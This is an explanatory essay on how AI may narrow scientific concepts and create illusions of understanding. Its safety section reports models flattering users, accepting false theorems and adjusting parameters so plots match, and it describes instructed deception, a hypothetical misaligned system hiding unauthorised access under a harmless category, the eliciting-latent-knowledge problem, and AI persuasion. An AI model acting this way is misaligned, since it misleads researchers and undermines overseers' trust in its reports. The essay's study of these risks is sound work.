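To pass Heidari and Mohseni's test, a scientific community must still be able to understand and contest its own claims. A community could fail without noticing, because people are poor judges of how much they understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett argue that AI could make this problem much worse. They do not oppose using AI in research, and they accept that the risks may be low when scientists use it for routine tasks or for work they could do themselves.

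From what scientists have written about AI, they identify four roles that people imagine for it:

- Oracle: it reads the literature and suggests hypotheses.
- Surrogate: it generates data to replace measurements or human participants.
- Quant: it analyses data too large or complex for people.
- Arbiter: it judges papers and funding proposals.

A system that proposes new cell types would mostly be a Quant. AI is attractive in every role because it seems faster and more objective than people. Messeri and Crockett do not expect better models to solve the problem, because people may trust a more capable system more readily.

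### Three illusions of understanding

Scientists have an illusion of understanding when they overestimate how well they understand a subject or how widely they have explored it. Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions. One could arise if nearly all biologists who study a tissue sorted its cells into types proposed by a single AI model.

Scientists who rely on AI could suffer from an illusion of explanatory depth. A biologist who can use a model's labels to predict responses to a drug may come to believe she knows why the responses differ, although the labels only correlate with them.

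The biologists could then have an illusion of exploratory breadth. They might compare every type with every other and feel that they had tested everything worth testing. But if an important property changes gradually across several types, nobody will think to look for it, because the vocabulary has no word for it.

Finally, the types could produce an illusion of objectivity. The model's developers chose which samples to train it on and what to reward, and another team's choices might have given different types. Yet the types look like facts about cells because a machine drew the boundaries between them.

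The illusion of depth has the strongest support from earlier experiments. Messeri and Crockett cite a study in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had no basis for this. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, and so did students who answered test questions with AI assistance. Most of these participants were not experts working in their own field. Messeri and Crockett say that scientists also overrate their explanations, and that the risk is greater when they use AI outside their own subject and can't tell when a result is too good to be true.

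Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* gives an example of such a result. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested an automated research system on data to which they had added noise. The system reported 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible. A newcomer might celebrate that accuracy instead of being suspicious of it, as a specialist might be.

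The illusions of breadth and objectivity are mostly predictions. Messeri and Crockett support them by analogy with the social sciences, where researchers relied more on self-reports and less on measurements of behaviour when online studies became popular. Confirming the illusion of breadth would require showing both that research has narrowed and that scientists have not noticed. The large studies published since their paper address only the narrowing.

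### Hypotheses for 121,640 papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzles behind their own papers. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background, and the researchers discarded passages that revealed the authors' hypotheses. They then had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses. Each author received the five that differed most and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. The study received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

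To measure variety, Bao and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The 19 models that answered without an extended reasoning step gave very similar hypotheses for the same paper. The five models that reasoned before answering differed more from one another and covered a wider range. The researchers could not establish whether that range was wider or narrower than people's.

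Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. People rarely proposed these, and every AI system proposed them even less often. In the abstract, they write that no model proposes them spontaneously, which overstates the result. They blame the training data, since scientists seldom publish failed experiments. The shortage matters because null results can help discredit a bad concept, as Michelson and Morley's did with the ether. But the researchers measured what the models did by default, and they might have got many more null hypotheses by asking for them.

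The scientists' own preferences could narrow research further. When they decided whether to adopt an idea, they gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. They also favoured ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. If an AI system offered a wide range of hypotheses, its users might still pick the familiar ones.

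The study has important limits. Its models include GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, which much stronger systems have since replaced. Only about one scientist replied for every 18 papers. Those who replied resembled those who did not in age, output, citations and past use of AI, but they may have been more curious about AI or more irritated by it. They rated only AI ideas, so the ratings cannot show whether colleagues would have suggested better ones. Every model also started from a puzzle that researchers had already formulated. That formulation is much of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem, so the study barely tests whether AI can propose new categories.

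Newer models still propose similar ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which 12 frontier models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI read papers in full and proposed ways to extend them. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas after the researchers allowed for overlap, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to 3.6. Laboratories that each consult a different company's model may therefore get much less variety than they expect. Comparing these figures with the same count for ten scientists would show how serious the problem is.

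An AI-generated idea can seem original to the person who receives it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), expert reviewers rated AI-generated ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for ideas from human researchers. AI can score well on novelty and still narrow the range of research, because many laboratories may receive the same idea and each find it new.

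### AI judges and human taste

If AI systems produce thousands of hypotheses, people will want an Arbiter to sort them. Bao and colleagues had three AI judges rate the same ideas that the scientists rated. The correlation between the judges' and scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the judges' scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges gave most ideas similar, fairly high scores.

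The judges did better when the researchers asked them directly to choose the better of two ideas. The best judge then agreed with the scientists 59–61% of the time, depending on the quality in question. Two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed at a similar rate, on 61% of such choices, though their task was different. The best judge's answers also changed when the researchers reworded the question.

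*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs, so the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. When an AI judge agrees weakly with experts, part of the reason is that the experts disagree among themselves.

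Bao and colleagues trained another model on the scientists' ratings. When judging novelty in biology, it picked the idea the scientist preferred 69% of the time. This shows that AI can learn much of a field's current taste, but they point out that communities revise their taste as they learn more. A model that perfectly reproduced the preferences of physicians in 1850 would probably have rated John Snow's theory of cholera poorly.

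### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that use AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Measure | Result for AI users or AI papers, compared with others |
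|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time for a junior scientist to become a project leader | 1.37 years shorter |
| Spread of topics | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers citing the same work also cite each other | 22% lower |

To measure the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They compared how much of the space was covered by samples of papers that used AI and samples of other papers. The papers that used AI covered less of it in all six sciences and in over 70% of the subfields. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, so questions with little data get less attention.

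This comparison cannot show that AI "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, as the paper's abstract says it does. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and such a small group can span a narrower range of topics than the rest without narrowing science as a whole. It could even add topics. To show that the overall range shrank, researchers would need evidence that scientists left other topics because of AI. Nearly all the AI papers also mention an AI method, and this shared subject alone could bring their points closer together.

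The career advantages may partly reflect how Hao and colleagues identified AI users. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of having used AI at least once, compared with 3% for a scientist with 3 papers. AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI did nothing for them. They still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes the result more convincing, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

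Most of these papers also used older methods. The most common include principal component analysis, which helped reveal the murmurations of elliptic curves. Many statisticians would not call it AI. Hao and colleagues call their results for language models preliminary. Their method also misses any use of AI that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scores higher on measures of novelty and receives more citations, and that the benefit depends on how researchers use AI. This is compatible with the narrower spread, because each paper might combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same data.

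Bao and colleagues looked for similar trends in 39 million papers from medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling for years, but rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Other things changed around then, including the amount of research on COVID-19. Language models may also have changed the wording of abstracts more than the findings. This study and Hao's are not fully independent, because the sociologist James Evans is an author of both and they use the same AI detector.

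### Why shared categories are risky

A decline in null results would distort what researchers believe, especially about small effects. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 1 point, and studies of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If nobody publishes a study that finds zero benefit or worse, the published results will average about 2 points, twice the true benefit. If the true benefit is 5 points, they will average 5.04, a negligible distortion.

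Shared tools create another problem, which Bao and colleagues include in a simulation. They treat each study's result as the true effect plus an error that all studies share and an error that is partly its own. More studies help to average out the independent errors but not the shared ones. If the errors of n studies have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

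σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

Averaging 100 uncorrelated studies reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/100. With a correlation of 0.2 between studies, the variance falls only to about σ²/5, as it would with five independent studies, and averaging a thousand studies would barely reduce it further.

Shared categories could easily produce such a correlation. If every laboratory uses a model that merges two cell types, they will all measure the average of two different responses, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation. The simulation shows what would follow from such errors but does not measure how common they are.

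People also led each other into the same errors long before AI, as physicians did when they all read Farr's records as evidence about air. Shared categories are still useful, because scientists can compare and combine results only if they mean the same thing by their terms. The danger is greatest when a field adopts one set of categories before anyone has tried another. Some groups could keep using an older classification or a different model, and check whether the main results still hold.

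### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark possible ones on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After introducing AI, the centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

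*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
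|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result is worrying because detecting adenomas prevents cancer. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower. But every centre introduced AI, so the study has no comparison group to rule out a seasonal change or a different mix of patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any loss may have mainly involved less dangerous growths.

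The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill. The less experienced ones found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well at the end as at the beginning. Three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

These results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the trial is compatible with a change in the odds of detection from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, while the Polish study is compatible with a fall of 11% to 47%. A fall of 20% would fit both, although the two studies counted different growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

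Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from forming a concept. A doctor looks for growths several times a day, and the software takes over the part the doctor would otherwise practise. A biologist may need a new category only a few times in her career, so a loss of the ability to form one would be much harder to detect.

To test scientists' understanding directly, researchers could randomly assign them to analyse a new dataset with or without AI. A month later, all of them would predict their scores on a test and then take it without help. The test would ask them to explain the result and apply it to new cases. If the AI group scored lower, they would have learned less. If they also overestimated their scores by more than the other group, AI would have given them an illusion of understanding.

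### Hypernormal science

An Asimov Press essay uses the term "hypernormal science" for a future in which AI makes ever better predictions within existing theories while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. The term extends "normal science", Kuhn's name for research within a paradigm. The essay argues that most AI systems learn to reduce errors on data that people have already divided into inputs and labels, so the systems inherit the categories in those data.

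Physicists in the mid-nineteenth century had separate laws for different electrical and magnetic effects. A system trained on their measurements might have predicted every one of these effects. James Clerk Maxwell instead replaced the laws with a few equations. These implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, which eventually led to radio. More recently, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal materials, but most were known structures with one element swapped for a similar one.

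Automated research systems could strengthen this tendency because they have to evaluate their own ideas. They usually score ideas on agreement with established results or approval from a simulated reviewer, and a good new framework might score badly on both.

An Asimov Press essay also describes a hypothetical AI system trained on centuries of animal breeders' records, which would predict the size and yield of offspring but never discover the gene. This example is less convincing, because Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units of inheritance from breeding experiments alone. When he let hybrid pea plants fertilise themselves, he got 705 plants with purple flowers and 224 with white, close to three to one. That ratio makes sense if each plant carries two copies of a factor and passes on one at random. A program that looked for the simplest rule behind such counts might propose the same factor.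 But Mendel had chosen traits with two clear forms, while many genes affect size and yield, so the breeders' records would have hidden the pattern. What people choose to record can therefore matter more than which algorithm they use.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues the opposite. Human intuition leads researchers to a few promising parts of an enormous space of possible theories and leaves most of it unexplored. AI systems could generate far more candidates, test them against data and propose experiments to choose between them. This argument is strong where people can already describe the space, as with a family of theories of gravity, but a program that searches one family still uses that family's concepts, however many theories it tests.

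Reasoning models covered a wider range of ideas than other models in Bao and colleagues' study, which weakens the claim that AI always returns to the most common ideas. Nobody has shown that this greater variety includes new categories. In a few cases, AI has also noticed things that people had not asked for, such as the repeats that Claude found beside a viral gene. Asimov Press acknowledges that trained models may already contain patterns that go beyond current theories, and that people could extract them. The risk of hypernormal science therefore comes more from how people train and use AI than from a fixed limit on what it can do.

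### Rewarding a search for new categories

Developers could try to reward systems for finding better concepts, and simplicity is an obvious quality to reward. According to Asimov Press, the symbolic regression program AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71. But people had chosen the variables and already knew the answers. Simple theories can also be wrong, as was J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it.

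Krenn and Champion want to turn curiosity, surprise and novelty into goals that a machine can calculate. Bao and colleagues similarly call for systems that seek out anomalies and collect new data, since a system that only reads published papers can only recombine them. But random noise is always surprising, so a system rewarded for surprise alone might keep studying the output of faulty instruments. It would be better to reward surprises that the system can later learn to predict, because noise never becomes predictable. Even then, the system could find many regularities that nobody has a use for.

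*The Alien Space of Science* looks for sensible research directions that scientists are unlikely to think of. Success would partly address the worry that AI makes research more uniform. However, scientists may be unlikely to think of an idea because it is unimportant. The study's AI judge agreed with experts, but this shows only that they favored the same reports.

Asimov Press proposes using AI to study how new theories arise. Researchers could run many groups of AI agents, some small and isolated and others large and well connected, and compare how often each group reorganises its concepts. They can't run this experiment with real laboratories, which always differ in many ways at once. But if all the agents use the same language model, even isolated groups will start with the same categories, and the experiment could underestimate how much isolation helps people think differently.

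## Safety: when the system that supplies the concepts is wrong, misaligned or misused

Research can narrow even when AI systems work as intended and their users mean well. The danger is greater if the system's categories are wrong, and greater still if someone benefits from the mistake.

A medical term from 1989 shows how a bad category can undermine the tests that should expose it. David Weissman and J. David Haddox described a teenager with leukaemia who appeared to be addicted to painkillers. They thought he was asking for more only because his doctors were undertreating his pain, and called this "pseudoaddiction". Companies that sold opioids later promoted the idea, so a patient who showed signs of addiction could seem to need a higher dose. Researchers can test whether a drug is rarely addictive by counting the patients who become addicted. But a doctor who has accepted the category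 may count the same patients as undertreated, and so treat evidence against the drug as a reason to prescribe more of it. A 2015 review found 224 articles that discussed pseudoaddiction and none that had tested whether it existed.

People invented and spread that category without AI. A widely used AI system could suggest a similar category, and ways to measure it, to thousands of laboratories at once. Asimov Press expects that AI could shorten a change in a field's core concepts from generations to years or months, which would leave people less time to notice a flaw.

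### What has happened and what people only fear

An AI system could introduce a bad category by mistake, by telling people what they want to hear, or by deliberately misleading them. People could also misuse the system to promote a category that suits them. The evidence for these four risks varies greatly.

| Cause | In scientific work | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Observed often | Observed often |
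| Telling people what they want to hear | Possible isolated cases | Observed often |
| Deliberate misdirection by a misaligned system | Only argued | Shown when researchers told a model to mislead |
| Misuse by people | Observed with human categories, only argued for AI-made ones | Shown with software for designing drugs |

Honest errors include Geneformer's features, which matched known biology but mostly failed to show which gene controls which.

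Language models tend to tell people what they want to hear, partly because developers train them on people's ratings and people like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The same year, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. Even the best performer, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the proof checker Lean would reject all of those proofs, but no similar check exists for a category that a model proposes to please a scientist. If a biologist suspects that a disease has an inflammatory subtype and asks a model to look for one, the model can nearly always find some group of patients that fits. In real research, Matthew Schwartz caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots match, though it may have been taking a shortcut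 rather than trying to please him.

A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might favour categories that hide something. For example, an AI system that helps people study other AI systems could propose a category of "harmless exploration" that includes attempts to gain unauthorised access. Later counts based on that category would understate dangerous behaviour. In tests Anthropic published in 2024, researchers told versions of Claude to steer people towards a wrong business decision. A version that pushed harder misled more people but also made them more suspicious. The tests show that a model can mislead people when instructed to, but not that any model has tried to corrupt a scientific vocabulary by itself.

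### Asking a model what it represents

People could catch many of these problems if they could ask a model what it represents and rely on the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult, using the example of an AI system guarding a diamond. A model predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and software picks the plan whose predicted video people would rate best. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, could look perfect on video. But to predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the trick. The problem is to train a reporter, a second network that reads the model's latent representation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

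People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases:

- A direct translator works out the answer from what the model represents.
- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people are right. When a trick fools people, only the direct translator reports it. If the training answers contain any human mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies them. Its answers can also flatter people by confirming what they already believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a dialogue in which someone asks such a model for a superintelligent insight, and the model answers that all problems are the fault of a group he dislikes.

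### Two diseases with one name

The same thing could happen in medicine. Suppose doctors give one name to a lung disease that has two underlying states, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 60 are in state A and 40 in state B. The usual drug helps 90% of patients in state A and 10% of those in state B. Doctors know only that it helps 58% of patients overall. A model trained on scans, blood tests and medical records has learned to distinguish the two states because this improves its predictions.

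Researchers now train a reporter to answer "How likely is the drug to help this patient?" They could grade it against doctors' answers or against what later happened to the patients. In the table, the error is the average squared difference between the reporter's answer and the answer used for grading, where an outcome is 1 if the drug helped the patient and 0 if it did not.

| Reporter | Answer in state A | Answer in state B | Error against doctors' answers | Error against outcomes |
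|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 90% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Human simulator | 58% | 58% | 0 | 0.24 |

Training on doctors' answers rewards a reporter that predicts what doctors would say (a "human simulator") and penalises one that reveals what the model has learned. Training on outcomes does the opposite, so researchers should use outcomes wherever they can.

But some questions have no outcome that anyone can measure in time. Suppose doctors follow the disease with a blood marker, and a new drug lowers the marker without helping the lungs. A doctor wants to know whether a patient on the drug is really better. If the marker and the patient's health always moved together in the training cases, both reporters gave the right answers there, so training cannot separate them. The human simulator will now report that the patient has improved.

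Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator must contain a model of how people reason. But if the predictive model is enormous and represents everything in terms of atoms, translating its numbers into "this patient is better" could be even more complicated than modelling human reasoning. Another is to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, because a direct translator can reuse work the model has already done. This is more promising, but it fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation to imitate. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard, but the problem remains open.

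Even a direct translator might not tell doctors about the two states. If a doctor asks whether a patient has the disease, the honest answer is yes in both cases. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the model's categories differ from the ones people use in their questions. Translating A and B into the doctors' single name is easy, but it loses the distinction the model discovered. Doctors would have to ask a more open question, such as whether these patients differ in any way that should affect their treatment, and they might need new words for the answer. An honest reporter is therefore necessary for learning new concepts by conversation, but not sufficient.

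Two states of one disease, A and B, would be an easy mismatch because both fit inside the old category. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases in which a model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than people's and may not even look like concepts.

### When two learners must share a concept

Ontology mismatch would be a smaller problem if good learners usually arrived at the same concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes something like this in his natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against the hypothesis, summarizes it as the claim that some short summaries of the world keep the information relevant for prediction, and that many kinds of minds should converge on them.

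Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such agreement is guaranteed. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. One agent's latent, Λ, is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

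If Λ is natural, any latent that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ must contain Λ. Redundancy puts Λ in both observations, and whatever explains their connection must include everything they share. For example, two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature and are otherwise unrelated, so any explanation of what they have in common needs something equivalent to temperature. Without further assumptions, these conditions are also the only ones that guarantee a translation.

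Suppose that, in the lung disease, a blood test and a scan are both positive in every patient in state A and both negative in every patient in state B. Both will then be positive in the 60% of patients who are in state A. If the single diagnosis fully explained the results, the two tests would be independent among patients with the disease, and both would be positive in only 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6). The old category therefore leaves a correlation unexplained, and any complete explanation has to distinguish A from B. This is encouraging, because doctors who noticed the correlation could find the two states without the model.

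Real tests make errors. A test that is right 90% of the time in both states still leaves nearly half of the uncertainty, measured in bits, about which state a patient is in. Redundancy then fails for single tests, though it may nearly hold between two large groups of tests. Wentworth and Lorell show that their results still hold under small errors, and that some data have no natural latent.

The theorem also doesn't ensure that the shared concept is useful. If one hospital's equipment leaves a trace in both the scan and the blood test, "treated at that hospital" may be a natural latent. Doctors and AI systems could discover it and mistake it for a form of the disease.

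### Do AI models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. One way to test it is to give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, then count how many of their captions are among the ten the language model represents most similarly to the original caption. With 1,001 pictures, the average overlap by chance would be 1%.

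Scientific models also resemble one another. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models trained on chemical formulas written as text and models trained on the positions of atoms represented small molecules in clearly related ways. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations of materials closer to those of the best model.

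But nearly all the models represented unfamiliar structures in similar, uninformative ways. Measures of overall similarity showed more agreement about these structures than about familiar ones. A new disease is likely to be unfamiliar in the same sense, so several AI systems might agree about it because none of them has learned much about it. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that a model's training data shaped its representation more than its design did. Models may therefore converge as much because they share training data as because they describe the same reality.

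Part of the convergence in other studies may be an artefact of how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that networks that use more numbers for each input look more alike by chance. Networks with more layers do too, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of another and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and measuring the similarity that remained. The trend towards greater overall similarity then largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were.

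Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) reply that the correction may have removed the trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a clearly positive trend with model size into a clearly negative one. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

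Shi and colleagues also examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which proposes that models share a large-scale structure of relationships even if the distances between items differ from model to model. Its evidence comes from spanning trees, the shortest networks that link all the items. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees added little evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

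Similar representations may also lead to different reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the early stages of processing, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Training made these models less alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612.

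*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. The disagreement is partly about how much similarity counts as convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if models do converge, this does not establish that they have found a single underlying reality.

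For someone deciding whether to adopt a machine's category, the more important question is whether models' concepts converge with people's. Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed new words for machine concepts, doubt that they will. A system that does what no person can do probably uses ideas that no person has, even if the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people. AlphaZero supports this view, though the grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn some of these ideas.

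### Studying a model without letting it act

People can also try to learn from a model's internals without relying on its answers. Evan Hubinger described this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led research at OpenAI on the inner workings of neural networks. People train a "microscope AI" to predict data, then study its internals and use what they learn to make their own decisions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would let people read everything the program has learned about languages without needing its translations.

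This would remove several dangers. The model takes no actions, and its developers don't reward it for being convincing, so training does little to encourage manipulation. It also doesn't need a reporter trained on human judgements. In the lung example, researchers would look for a direction in the model's latent representation that separates the patients into two groups, then check whether the groups respond differently to the drug. The direction could still reflect a quirk of one hospital's equipment, and people could still misuse what they learned.

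The main drawback of microscope AI is that it is less useful than agents, AI systems that act on their own. With a microscope, for example, people would have had to do most of the work in the search that found the CRISPR-like repeats. Olah agreed that microscopes probably couldn't compete with agents, but he hoped that AI researchers might come to value understanding more, or that a developer with a long lead could wait.

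A microscope also has to show people what the model has learned. Olah thought a full explanation of a network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the huge program at the core of many operating systems, but that people could still understand it. He expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models approached human ability, and then to become alien while remaining clear.

In 2026, researchers can learn about biology, to a limited extent, by examining the insides of protein and DNA models. Sparse autoencoders have helped fill gaps in protein databases and suggested that DNA fragment length might reveal Alzheimer's disease. But a list of features is far from a full explanation. A biologist who spent ten minutes on each of the 16,384 features in one recent protein dictionary would need about a year and a half of full-time work, and she would still not know how the features combine.

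A researcher's existing knowledge limits what she will recognise in a protein model. *AI as Biology’s Digital Microscope*, a post about tracing the internal workings of these models, warns that they may contain circuits for mechanisms that biologists have not yet characterised. Researchers increasingly ask a language model to label features, which brings back the reporter problem, because the language model may give the description biologists would find most natural even if it is wrong. Blind tests on new proteins could show whether a label is wrong.

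These tools can therefore help people find individual concepts, which is all that finding a useful new category requires. Ruling out hidden goals requires showing that a model contains nothing else of importance, and the tools cannot yet do that.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Unlike a microscope, a chatbot can argue for its concepts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June that has since been revised, compared AI systems with people who had strong incentives to persuade. In the first three of its four experiments, members of the public discussed a UK policy by text and rated their agreement with it before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

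| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, up from 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to recognise inaccurate claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what they were told was wrong.

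In the fourth experiment, AI increased charity donations over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and scientists judging a concept in their own field may be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it was still 5.4 points. The experiments also tested systems that researchers had told to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues say a misaligned system could sway its auditors, but they did not test this.

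Suppose that half of a system's proposed categories are good, and that it convinces a scientist of 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. A category that convinces her then has a 57% chance of being good, only slightly higher than the 50% chance it had before she heard the argument. If the system were equally convincing about good and bad categories, being convinced would give her no evidence that a category is good. She would learn more from a short proposal with a few claims that she can check, and from a test on cases that the system did not choose. Waiting may also help, since much of the effect of a long conversation wears off.

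### The same concept can treat or harm

A correct concept from an honest system can still be dangerous. Understanding how an infection escapes the immune system can help biologists design a better vaccine, but it can also help someone make the infection harder to stop. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported reversing the penalty for toxicity in drug-design software. The software then used the same concept of toxicity that had helped it avoid harmful drugs to propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The scientists made none of them.

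Some developers respond by leaving data out of training. Evo 2's training data exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the model performs poorly on them. The data do include viruses that infect bacteria, which is why researchers could find the model's feature for viral DNA in bacterial genomes. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to people developing treatments for viral diseases. It is a weaker safeguard than it would be for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further on the missing data.

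General-purpose models learn from so much text that excluding some of it cannot remove all dangerous knowledge, so their developers also test what the models can do and restrict access. OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed their own products. OpenAI first applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

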